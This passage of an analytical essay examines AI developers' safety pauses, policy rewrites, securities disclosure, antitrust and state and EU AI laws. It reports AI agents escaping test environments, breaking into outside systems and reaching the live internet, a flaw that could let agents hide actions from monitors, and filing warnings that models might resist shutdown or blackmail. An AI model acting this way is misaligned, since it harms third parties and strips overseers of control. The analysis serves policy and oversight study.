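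Anthropic's reason was that the risk to the world depends on what all developers do. If it paused while others carried on, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. It added that this situation had not yet arisen. It had also found it too rigid to list exact safeguards for future models, and now prefers to ask what a convincing argument for safety would have to show.

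In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund call the rewrite the policy's most significant update so far. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi is harsher and writes that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. If Anthropic had always meant to pause only when others did, it could have put that in the policy in 2023.

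The imaginary three-month delay shows how much Anthropic's argument depends on guesswork. Even when a rival's release cancels three-quarters of the benefit, a company that delays alone still leaves society $4.5 billion better off. That gain would disappear if losing the lead to a careless rival raised the chance of a $5 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point, which is too small an effect for anyone to measure. Anthropic could be right that pausing alone would do harm, but a company that wanted to keep selling could make the same argument, and outsiders couldn't tell which motive was the real one.

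### Who may waive the policy, and who may rewrite it

Anthropic's staff write a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it and decide whether to go ahead, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust see it afterwards. But if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the report.

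The trustees have no formal say over ordinary releases, but this gives them one over the excuse a company in a race is most likely to use. They can also demand an outside review of a report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. However, the reports do not accompany each new model, so the trustees' approval could come after customers are using the model. The board also only has to consult the trust before changing the policy, including this rule.

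Anthropic issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. In the policy's first year, the company finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and the next version extended the interval between tests to six months, according to Anthropic's change log (2026). In May 2025 the company narrowed the group of insiders that its stricter security standard had to protect against. Eight days later it applied that standard for the first time, to a new model.

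Both changes are defensible, since rushed tests can be worse than late ones and few of the excluded insiders could have stolen a model. But if a company can edit its promise shortly before keeping it becomes burdensome, the promise only describes the company's current intentions. That is useful to know, but much weaker than a commitment. OpenAI has the same freedom. It announced in August 2026 that it would change the Preparedness Framework, and no outsider has to approve the new text.

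### Could anyone sue over a broken promise?

A contract needs an offer that someone accepts by giving something in return. A developer's published framework is hard to read as an offer when the developer calls it voluntary and reserves the right to change it. A large customer could write the framework into its purchase contract and sue if the developer broke it, but a court would normally compensate the customer only for its own losses.

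Employees have a slightly better argument, because they give their work in return. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), a telephone company had told its managers it would find them new jobs if theirs disappeared, unless its business conditions changed materially. It later dropped the policy. The California Supreme Court held that an employer may end such an open-ended policy after a reasonable time, with reasonable notice, and without taking away benefits employees have already earned. Anthropic's pause promise had lasted nearly two and a half years, which is probably long enough. But its notice was poor, since Anthropic (2026) announced the new policy on the day it took effect.

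Courts can also enforce a promise without a contract if the person who made it should have expected others to rely on it, somebody reasonably did, and leaving it unenforced would be unjust. The best plaintiff might be a researcher who turned down a higher salary elsewhere because of the pause promise. Anthropic would answer that it had always called the policy a living document. Even if the researcher won, a judge would probably award the lost pay rather than order a halt to a training run.

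Consumer protection law is more promising. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers about something likely to affect their choices. Since the late 1990s it has used that power against companies that break their own privacy policies, which were also voluntary promises. A developer that published a framework and secretly ignored it would be in a similar position, at least if customers cared about the promise. California's suit against OpenAI includes an accusation of this kind, that the company misled the public about its safeguards.

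But this law punishes false statements, so a developer can avoid penalties by announcing a change to its policy before acting on it, as Anthropic did in February. The law may even lead companies to promise less, because a vague policy is harder to break than a precise one.

A company's promise becomes much stronger when it is written into an order that the company cannot change. Facebook agreed to an FTC order about privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle a charge that it had violated the order. If California wins its case, or OpenAI settles, a judge could order specific safeguards, and OpenAI would be in contempt of court if it dropped them. A charter could have a similar effect if it made an evaluation a limit on the company's powers. OpenAI's agreement with California already protects the powers of its safety committee, but it does not stop the company from changing the thresholds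 in the Preparedness Framework.

Some laws now require developers to publish a framework and follow it. Anthropic addresses those laws in separate compliance documents, and OpenAI has published a *Frontier Governance Framework* alongside its older framework. A regulator may therefore be unable to enforce a promise made in a company's better-known policy.

### What stopped in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic halted or held back work on at least seven occasions between July and November.

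| When in 2026 | Trigger | What stopped | For how long | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Research runs in which OpenAI's frontier models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | Limited code execution returned fairly quickly, the rest case by case | OpenAI |
| August | The same attack, and signs that Astra was Critical | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | OpenAI |
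| August | The same | OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind | Until 28 August | OpenAI |
| Summer | Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems during tests | External hacking evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Anthropic |
| 20 September | An OpenAI research model gained limited internet access | Training and evaluation of the most capable models, and most other use of them with tools | 11 days | OpenAI |
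| Late September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks | Its public release, planned for October | Still held back on 18 November | OpenAI |
| November | No incident, according to Anthropic | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks, to January | Anthropic |

In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. This training encourages models to look for shortcuts, some of which lead out of the test environment. OpenAI had monitored only the runs it considered riskiest, and it admitted that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that Anthropic found break-ins by its own models after OpenAI's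 disclosure. Anthropic described its suspensions in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

OpenAI began its September pause after spotting a problem on the 20th, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. It then set teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents escaped from their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Its frontier models now train without live internet access.

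OpenAI itself decided when its repairs were good enough. In an earlier pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI risks, had found several further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had patched the flaws affecting the safeguards it uses in practice, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the two evaluators had not verified the fixes.

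OpenAI's managers apparently stopped the work and the Safety and Security Committee reviewed it, though the committee may have pressed for some of the stops in private. OpenAI's August announcement mentions neither the committee nor the board. After the July attack, OpenAI had promised to go through its findings with the committee once its own review was complete. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, says that the company holds models back when it needs more time to meet its standards, and that the committee may oversee such decisions.

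OpenAI had resumed training by early December, but as of its last statement on GPT-6.1 Astra, it had not released the model. Anthropic's new training run was due to begin in January. The next Claude model will not reach customers until its training is finished, although some headlines gave January as the delayed release date.

### Duty, prudence or fear

OpenAI had some duty to act in August. Its framework required stronger safeguards for a Critical model, and its charter forbade the directors to weigh investors' returns in safety decisions. But it also had a business reason to act, because a company whose agents break into other people's computers faces lawsuits, possible prosecution and worried customers. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Pausing to stop further break-ins may well have been worth more to investors than it cost,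 in which case even an ordinary company's board would have paused.

Developers also faced pressure from regulators. California was investigating the Hugging Face attack, and any developer that kept training after a second escape would have struggled to defend its conduct. It is impossible to tell from the public record how much this pressure mattered relative to the other motives. But OpenAI's pauses were closely tied to particular faults, and it resumed training soon after fixing them, which looks more like prudence than an attempt to impress officials.

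Anthropic's November delay is harder to explain by self-protection. Dario Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had caused it, and that Anthropic would extend it if dissatisfied with its progress by January (The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026)). The company is using the time to protect its model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. Neither of the policy's promises to delay seems to have applied. Anthropic acted under the freedom to pause that the policy reserves, and the founders, whose votes protect the board from investors, were able to let it do so.

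The costs of the pauses are mostly unknown. In August, OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* mentions "a real competitive cost" from the September pause. OpenAI gave no dollar figure. At the imaginary developer's rate of $20 billion for three months, an 11-day pause would cost about $2.4 billion and a six-week pause about $9 billion. These figures are probably too high, because a company can make up some lost training time later and its existing models keep selling.

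Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*), but Anthropic's shares were up 8.37% at about $99 on the day he announced it. This suggests that a developer can announce a delay of this length without frightening the market. The delay may still have cost Anthropic money, since a loss of $9 billion would be well under 1% of the company's value and would hardly show on a day when the price moved by more than 8%.

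The training stops were also short, lasting days or weeks, and the model that OpenAI has held back longest is a follow-up to one already on sale. Nobody outside the companies has yet seen how either would handle a pause that threatened a year's revenue.

### The argument that no company can pause alone

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei asked for independent evaluators with the kind of access employees have, coordination between governments and industry, and international cooperation. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported him. Critics worried that tighter rules would restrict competition and give established developers more influence over industry standards, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*.

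Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman pledged to match it, according to the Indian news agency ANI. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that outside evaluators were working inside Anthropic by the end of November. It is less clear how far OpenAI has fulfilled Altman's pledge, though the METR and Redwood review shows what outsiders can find when a company gives them access. Such evaluators can't stop a training run, but they are useful because they make it harder for managers to claim that nobody warned them. How useful they are depends on whether they may tell the board, a regulator or the public what they have seen.

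The coordination with government produced a much weaker promise. On 29 September Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own controls, but none of these measures obliges anyone to pause. Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that one company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to put the public at risk.

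He made a stronger promise when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Hindustan Times reported that the company would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not bend to business or political pressure. On thezvi's reading of the share prospectus, Anthropic had told investors that it would not slow frontier AI development on its own. The two statements are consistent if Anthropic will wait for its own models to be safe but will not wait merely to slow the industry down. The pledge contains no test or deadline, and Anthropic decides how much confidence it needs.

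Eleven days later Amodei published a sequel, presented as "Part Two" of the September essay (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". He wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successors. He has chosen a 14-day wait for Anthropic alone. The difference gives a rough idea of how cautious a company that takes the risk seriously will be when its rivals don't have to do the same.

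OpenAI reached a similar conclusion on the same day. It proposed that developers cross agreed capability thresholds only after showing that their safeguards are good enough, so that a cautious company would not fall behind. It suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traced the idea to an essay OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published eight days earlier.

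### When competitors may agree to slow down

Competitors that share the cost of a pause by agreeing to one may break the law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn agreements to fix prices or cut output without considering justifications, and judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to release nothing new for three months, their customers would miss out on better products and the companies would face less pressure from each other. A judge could well treat that as a cut in output. Companies risk fines that can reach $100 million or more, individuals risk prison, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

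A sincere concern for safety might not save the agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI developers could argue that their case is different because their pause would be temporary and the danger is much larger, but relying on that argument would be a serious legal risk.

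Less ambitious cooperation is legally safer. Competitors can usually share information about security flaws or develop common tests, as long as each decides for itself what to sell and when. They may also lobby together for a law that slows all of them down, because the courts protect joint petitions to the government. Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals is also lawful, because Anthropic would be responding to what they do without any agreement.

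Public calls for a joint slowdown fall somewhere in between. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, after its chief executive used a call with stock analysts to invite a competitor to end a price war, though no agreement followed. An essay asking Congress for speed limits is very different from that call, but a chief executive who told rivals that his company would delay its next model if they delayed theirs would be closer to it.

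The White House accord doesn't solve the antitrust problem. In the 1930s oil companies bought up surplus petrol to keep prices from falling, and argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that such approval gave them no immunity, because Congress had set a procedure for granting immunity and the companies had not followed it. Even with the president's name on the accord, a pause agreed among its signatories would face the same objection.

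Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, or it could require every developer to wait, which would make an agreement unnecessary. The Defense Production Act, an older statute, might also help. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors to meet a threat to national defence, and it gives companies that act within one a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Officials used the procedure during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies, but they would have to stretch it to cover a decision to produce less. The procedure could make a joint pause lawful without obliging any company to join.

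## What investors must be told about safety

A developer may prefer to keep quiet about what its tests found, whether or not it pauses. American securities law, which governs what companies tell people who buy their shares, limits how much it can withhold. Both investors and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), enforce the law. Congress wrote it to protect investors' money, but evidence that a model is dangerous can also be evidence that the company's shares are worth less, and the company may then have to disclose it.

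### When a fact is material

Most of these rules apply only to material facts. Under *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Supreme Court explained in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an event that might happen depends on both its probability and its size.

Suppose a test shows that releasing the imaginary developer's model would add one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that makes the company's shares worthless. The company is worth $1.5 trillion, so investors' expected loss is $15 billion, or 1% of its value. No fixed percentage makes a fact material, so lawyers could argue either way. If the added risk were a tenth of a point, the expected loss would be $1.5 billion, which a judge could easily call immaterial for a company of that size. The expected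 harm to the world would still be $5 billion, but harm to others makes a fact material only if it also matters to investors.

### Lies, half-truths and silence

The main rule against fraud, Rule 10b-5, covers shares in both listed and private companies. It forbids misstating a material fact, or leaving one out if the omission makes something else the company said misleading.

Suppose a model gave useful instructions for making a biological weapon in an internal test. If the company announces that the model passed every test, it is lying. If it announces only that it tests every model for this danger, it is telling a half-truth, because readers will assume that the results were good. If it says nothing about its tests, investors usually cannot sue over its silence under this rule.

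The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024) that breaking Item 303, an SEC regulation about known trends that could affect a company's results, does not by itself give investors a claim under the part of Rule 10b-5 that deals with misleading statements. Macquarie owned a business that stored high-sulphur fuel oil, and an international rule was about to restrict the oil's use in ships. Moab Partners, an investor, claimed that Macquarie should have disclosed this threat under Item 303.

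Cleary Gottlieb's *Supreme Court Rejects Private Cause of Action for "Pure Omissions"* explains that the Court counts silence as a pure omission when nothing about the situation gives the silence meaning. A half-truth, by contrast, tells the truth "only so far as it goes", a phrase quoted in Baker and Dikkers's *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab* (2024). According to the official summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's decision, investors can still sue over half-truths, and the SEC can still punish a company for breaking Item 303.

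The ruling gives developers a reason to publish less, because the more detail a company publishes about its safety tests, the more statements investors can check against its internal records.

Claims about safety are often opinions. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a prospectus, the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis. "We believe this model is safe" could therefore be misleading if the company's testers had advised against release, although one dissenting tester might not be enough.

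### The prospectus and later reports

The law is strictest about the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, buyers can sue if it contains a false statement or a half-truth, or omits a material fact that the rules required the company to disclose. They do not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Directors and the investment banks that sell the shares are also liable, unless they show they investigated properly.

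Section 11 counts buyers' losses only below the offer price, which was $83 for Anthropic, so buyers have nothing to claim while the shares are worth more than that. The shares traded at about $99 on 30 November. Buyers must also show that their shares came from the offering. That will be hard for people who bought on the market, because employees could sell some of their own shares from the first day.

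After listing, a company files quarterly and annual reports and must report certain events within four business days. Investors who sue over these reports mostly rely on Rule 10b-5, which requires them to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. They must present strong evidence of this before they can demand internal documents, so without a leak, a stockholder may be unable to show that managers had seen an alarming test result.

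The SEC also requires companies to describe the material factors that make their shares a risky investment. Its staff can ask for fuller warnings before an offering, as National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains. Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft on 1 June 2026 and amended it five times before filing publicly in October.

### Anthropic's 93 pages of risks

In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* drafted a risk factor for an AI company, warning that the company's products might "precipitate the collapse of civilization". The warnings in Anthropic's actual filing turned out to be similar. KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) reports that they fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's.

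Anthropic warned investors of existential risk, chemical weapons and systems that do harm without human intervention. It explained how these dangers could affect its business, as the rules require. For example, it said a serious accident at another developer could lead to a public backlash and new regulation that would hurt Anthropic too.

Anthropic's warnings about misaligned behaviour are more specific. It wrote that models might "resist shutdown" or use blackmail to stay in operation, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In a draft quoted by Wang and Soni (2026) in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, it also called models' possible awareness of being evaluated "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Claude does a growing share of Anthropic's safety research, so a misaligned model could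 undermine it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that Anthropic expects it may become less able to measure how well aligned its models are.

Anthropic described releasing a model as a judgement call that it could get wrong, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a passage in which the company says it might discover a dangerous capability only after customers had the model, and then have to withdraw or retrain it "at significant expense".

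Anthropic warned investors that its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against other interests, and that its precautions might slow its progress. But in the draft that Wang and Soni read, it also described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. Anthropic could therefore point to a warning if a stockholder later complained that it had been too cautious or too hasty.

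The warnings are vaguer about numbers. The September draft did not disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety research. None of the warnings that reporters quoted gives a probability of catastrophe, although Nolan notes that Dario Amodei has estimated a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity. thezvi found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and thinks the company played down how much it would pay for safety. If so, an investor who lost money during a long pause could argue that the warning about the mission was too weak, though the many other warnings would make that argument hard to win.

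### How a warning protects the company

Observer's *Major Tech Companies Are Quietly Warning of A.I. Risks in SEC Filings* (2024) notes that companies often use risk factors to prevent stockholder suits. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft had all added warnings about AI by then. Meta told investors that it could not guarantee how others would use its models.

Such warnings protect the company because someone who bought shares after it described a danger will struggle to prove that it hid the danger. Congress has strengthened this protection for listed companies, which are generally not liable to investors for a wrong forecast if they gave meaningful warnings with it. That law does not cover initial public offerings, but courts apply a similar principle to them.

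Warning investors about a danger does not oblige a company to reduce it. Anthropic's prospectus includes the standard notice that the SEC has neither approved nor disapproved the shares. The SEC's staff could ask Anthropic to explain more clearly how its models might help someone build a weapon, but they could not ask for a safer model. The imaginary developer could describe the 3% risk of disaster in full, refuse the three-month delay and still comply with securities law.

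### Risks that have already happened

A warning can mislead investors if it describes something as a possibility when it has already happened. In 2018 Google found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosing the flaw would attract regulators' attention. Google's parent, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit by investors to proceed, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

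Facebook similarly warned that someone might misuse its users' data when it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. In 2019 it paid the SEC $100 million to settle the resulting charges, without admitting or denying them. Appeals courts disagree about when such warnings mislead investors, and at least one has reasoned that investors read risk factors as warnings about the future, not as reports on the present. The Supreme Court took up Facebook's case but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question.

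Anthropic seems to have learned from these cases. It told investors that it had caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to attack roughly 30 targets in September 2025, a few of them successfully, rather than presenting hacking with its models as merely possible. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company also cited the recent cybersecurity incidents as examples of what autonomous AI can do. Anthropic could more safely say that models "could" attempt blackmail, because it had already published a test in which Claude did so in a fictional scenario.

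### A dangerous capability, a week before release

Suppose the imaginary developer is listed, and a week before it releases a model, a test shows that the model can help a novice make a biological weapon. The company has no general duty to tell investors that day. The SEC's list of events that companies must report within four business days has no entry for dangerous capabilities. It does include material cybersecurity incidents, which could cover the model breaking into the company's own systems, but not a bad test result. Nasdaq expects listed companies to disclose material news promptly, but it lets them wait in some circumstances if they can keep the news confidential, and investors can't sue to enforce its rule.

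What the company has to disclose depends mostly on what it does next:

| The company's next step | If it is listed | If it is private |
|---|---|---|
| It postpones the release and says nothing | It discloses a material delay or new risk in its next regular report | It tells investors only if a contract requires it |
| It releases the model and says that it passed its safety tests | It has lied to the whole market, and investors can sue if the lie was material and cost them money | It has lied to anyone then buying or selling its shares, who can sue on the same conditions |
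| It sells new shares | It discloses the result, if material, to every buyer in the prospectus | It must not mislead the buyers, who can ask about tests before they pay |
| It tells one large investor | It tells the public too, unless that investor agrees to keep the news confidential | It may leave the others uninformed |

The next regular report could be months away. If the test took place just after the company filed its third-quarter report in November, its annual report might not be due until the end of March. Meanwhile, managers who know a material result must not trade the company's shares. If the company had announced a release date, it could not keep repeating it after deciding to postpone.

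OpenAI, which is still private, was seeking investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, excluding the new money, according to The Paypers. If it found such a capability during the fundraising, it would have to correct any safety claim the result had made false, and do so before taking investors' money, though the correction could be in a confidential document. A private company that gives its staff large amounts of stock as pay must also give them a description of the risks, which it can keep confidential too.

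In either case, securities law does not require the company to warn the people the weapon might kill. Safety statutes, which the next section covers, require some reports to officials.

### Inspecting the company's records

A stockholder who suspects wrongdoing can ask to see the company's records before suing. Delaware sets no minimum shareholding for this, but the stockholder needs a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing, and some credible evidence of it. Part of the evidence against Blue Bell's directors came from such a request.

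In March 2025 Delaware narrowed this right mainly to formal records, such as minutes and the papers that directors received before they acted. A stockholder could probably obtain the alarming test result if the directors saw it before they voted to release the model. If only the safety team saw it, the stockholder would normally need strong evidence that further documents were necessary. Companies can also insist on confidentiality, so an inspection may lead to a lawsuit before the public learns what it found.

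The 2025 changes may help OpenAI's stockholders in one respect, because the records open to inspection now include contracts in which a company promises a stockholder not to act without someone's consent. The unpublished contract that gives OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee its right of approval may be one of these. If so, an employee with a single voting share and a proper purpose could ask to read it, unless the employee had waived the right to inspect records, as some private companies require.

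### Proposals at annual meetings

Stockholders of a listed company can also propose a resolution for its annual meeting. Under the thresholds the SEC adopted in 2020, they must have held at least $2,000 of stock for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one year. The resolutions are normally advisory, so the board can ignore even a majority vote.

Arjuna Capital, an investment firm, asked Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet to report on the risk that generative AI would spread misinformation. Its proposal won about 21% of the vote at Microsoft in December 2023, 17% at Meta in May 2024 and 18% at Alphabet that June. Mark Zuckerberg held roughly 60% of the votes at Meta, so the 17% was more than two-fifths of the votes he didn't hold. In December 2024, another group's proposal that Microsoft report on how it obtains data to train AI won about 36%. None of the four proposals asked a company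 to delay a model or to report on catastrophic risk.

The SEC's staff have since made it easier for companies to keep shareholder proposals off the ballot. In February 2025 they gave companies more room to exclude proposals about ordinary business. That November they stopped ruling on most disputes over exclusion for the season that ended in September 2026, so a company could exclude a proposal based on its own view of the rules, and a proponent who disagreed would have to sue.

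At the closing price on Anthropic's first day of trading, a stockholder needed 258 shares to reach the $25,000 threshold for submitting a proposal. Someone who bought them that day could not submit one until November 2027, and the founders could then defeat it with their 50.1% of the vote. A large minority vote might still embarrass the founders, especially if Anthropic's employees supported the proposal.

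### Exaggerated safety claims

In August 2025 stockholders sued Tesla and Elon Musk, accusing them of hiding how dangerous the company's self-driving cars were. They sued after reports of traffic violations in the first public trial of Tesla's robotaxis in Austin. In 2024 a federal judge had dismissed an earlier suit over Tesla's claims about self-driving.

The SEC's AI cases in 2025 concerned claims about what products could do. In January it found that Presto Automation had misled investors about its system for taking restaurant orders, which needed far more human help than the company had claimed. In April the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases that workers in fact made by hand. Investigators can test such claims by counting how often a human steps in, but proving that a product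 was not "safe" is much harder. Courts also often treat phrases such as "committed to safety" as too vague for investors to rely on.

California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI concerns an AI developer's claims about its safeguards, but the state sued under consumer law on the public's behalf. None of these cases depends on whether a company hid a test for dangerous capabilities from investors.

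After Claude broke into outside systems, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a critic's list that says the company later walked the letter back. If a company made such a claim to investors while its own researchers had serious evidence against it, the investors could argue that the claim was a half-truth. An honest early misreading of the evidence would not be fraud.

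### Would more disclosure make anyone safer?

One objection is that securities law protects investors rather than the public. A fact can matter greatly to the public but very little to investors, who may even welcome a dangerous capability if it also makes the model better at profitable work. When stockholders win damages, the company and its insurers normally pay, so the other stockholders bear part of the cost, while people harmed by the model receive none of that money.

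Even so, the public gets some benefit, because customers, reporters and officials can read a prospectus too. Anthropic's admission that models may recognise its tests is useful to anyone deciding how far to trust those tests. But disclosure can change a decision about a release only if someone with the power to act reads it in time.

A second objection is that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from looking for danger. A developer that never tests whether its model can help people make biological weapons has no bad result to hide, and under Rule 10b-5 honest ignorance is usually a defence. The Google+ memo shows how managers can see disclosure as the threat. Lawyers may also advise safety staff to put less in writing, which would leave directors, as well as plaintiffs, with less evidence.

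Other rules, however, encourage testing. A company is liable for a false statement in its prospectus even if it didn't know the statement was false, and directors and bankers need to show that they investigated, so all of them have reason to ask for tests before an offering. Directors also risk breaching their oversight duty if they don't try to learn about central risks. But these duties leave a company largely free to choose easy tests.

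Congress could protect companies from investor suits over safety test results that they promptly report to a safety regulator in confidence. Companies would then have less reason to avoid testing, and the results would reach a regulator that might be able to stop a release. Investors would give up some of their right to know, and the public would depend on the regulator to act on what it learned.

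## Laws and liability that make safety compulsory

If a statute required the imaginary developer to test its model for three more months, its directors could no longer treat the delay as a business decision. Knowingly skipping the tests would breach their duty of loyalty, however profitable it was, and an exculpation clause would not protect them from paying damages.

Investors could still replace the board, but the new directors would face the same law, and no court would enforce a contract that required the company to skip the tests. Anthropic's founders may vote their shares however they like, but the directors they elect could not lawfully approve a release without the tests. The statute would apply equally to OpenAI and to Meta and SpaceX, which have no mission guardian.

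A statute also binds competitors. If every developer waited, the delay would save investors more than the $8 billion it cost them. But each would still be tempted to cheat, because releasing while the others waited would save it $8 billion and could win it perhaps $12 billion of their business. The law therefore needs penalties large enough to deter early release.

### Five laws compared

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at the most capable models. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a chapter on general-purpose models that covers the same companies. All four laws identify these models partly by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. A fifth law, California's SB 813, concerns the auditors who might check the models.

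The table follows the texts of the statutes. The California texts are in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) and *SB 813* (2026), the New York text is in the amending bill published by the New York State Senate, and the Illinois text is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California SB 53 | California SB 813 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
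|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Auditors who want the state's recognition | As in SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in SB 53 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Safeguards | Only those in the company's own plan | None | Only those in the company's own plan | Only those in the company's own plan | Must assess and mitigate systemic risks and secure the model |
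| Published framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | Not in the Act, though its code of practice asks for a framework |
| Incident report | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | As in New York | Without undue delay |
| Independent audit | No | Voluntary | No | Every year, from 2028 | No yearly audit, but the regulator can evaluate a model |
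| Power to stop a release | None | None | None on safety grounds | None on safety grounds | No approval before release, but the regulator can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Government Operations Agency, over auditors | Attorney general, and an office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general, and the state's emergency management agency | European Commission |
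| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | None | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | As in New York | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027, with the agency's rules due a year later | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, except as shown | Duties on 2 August 2025, fines on 2 August 2026 |

Only the European law compels a developer to reduce the danger. It doesn't specify which safeguards are enough, but a code of practice fills in some of the detail. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed the code, while Meta has refused. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, under criteria they write themselves. But the Commission can evaluate the model, and if it has a serious and well-founded concern about systemic risk, it can demand more safeguards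 or a recall. The law is still weaker than the system for new medicines, which a company can't sell until a regulator has approved them.

### Plans that companies write for themselves

The three state laws on developers require each large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what precautions it then takes, and how it manages models that only its own staff use. No official approves the framework, so a developer could presumably comply by writing that its chief executive weighs the safety staff's advice against other considerations, and then following that procedure.

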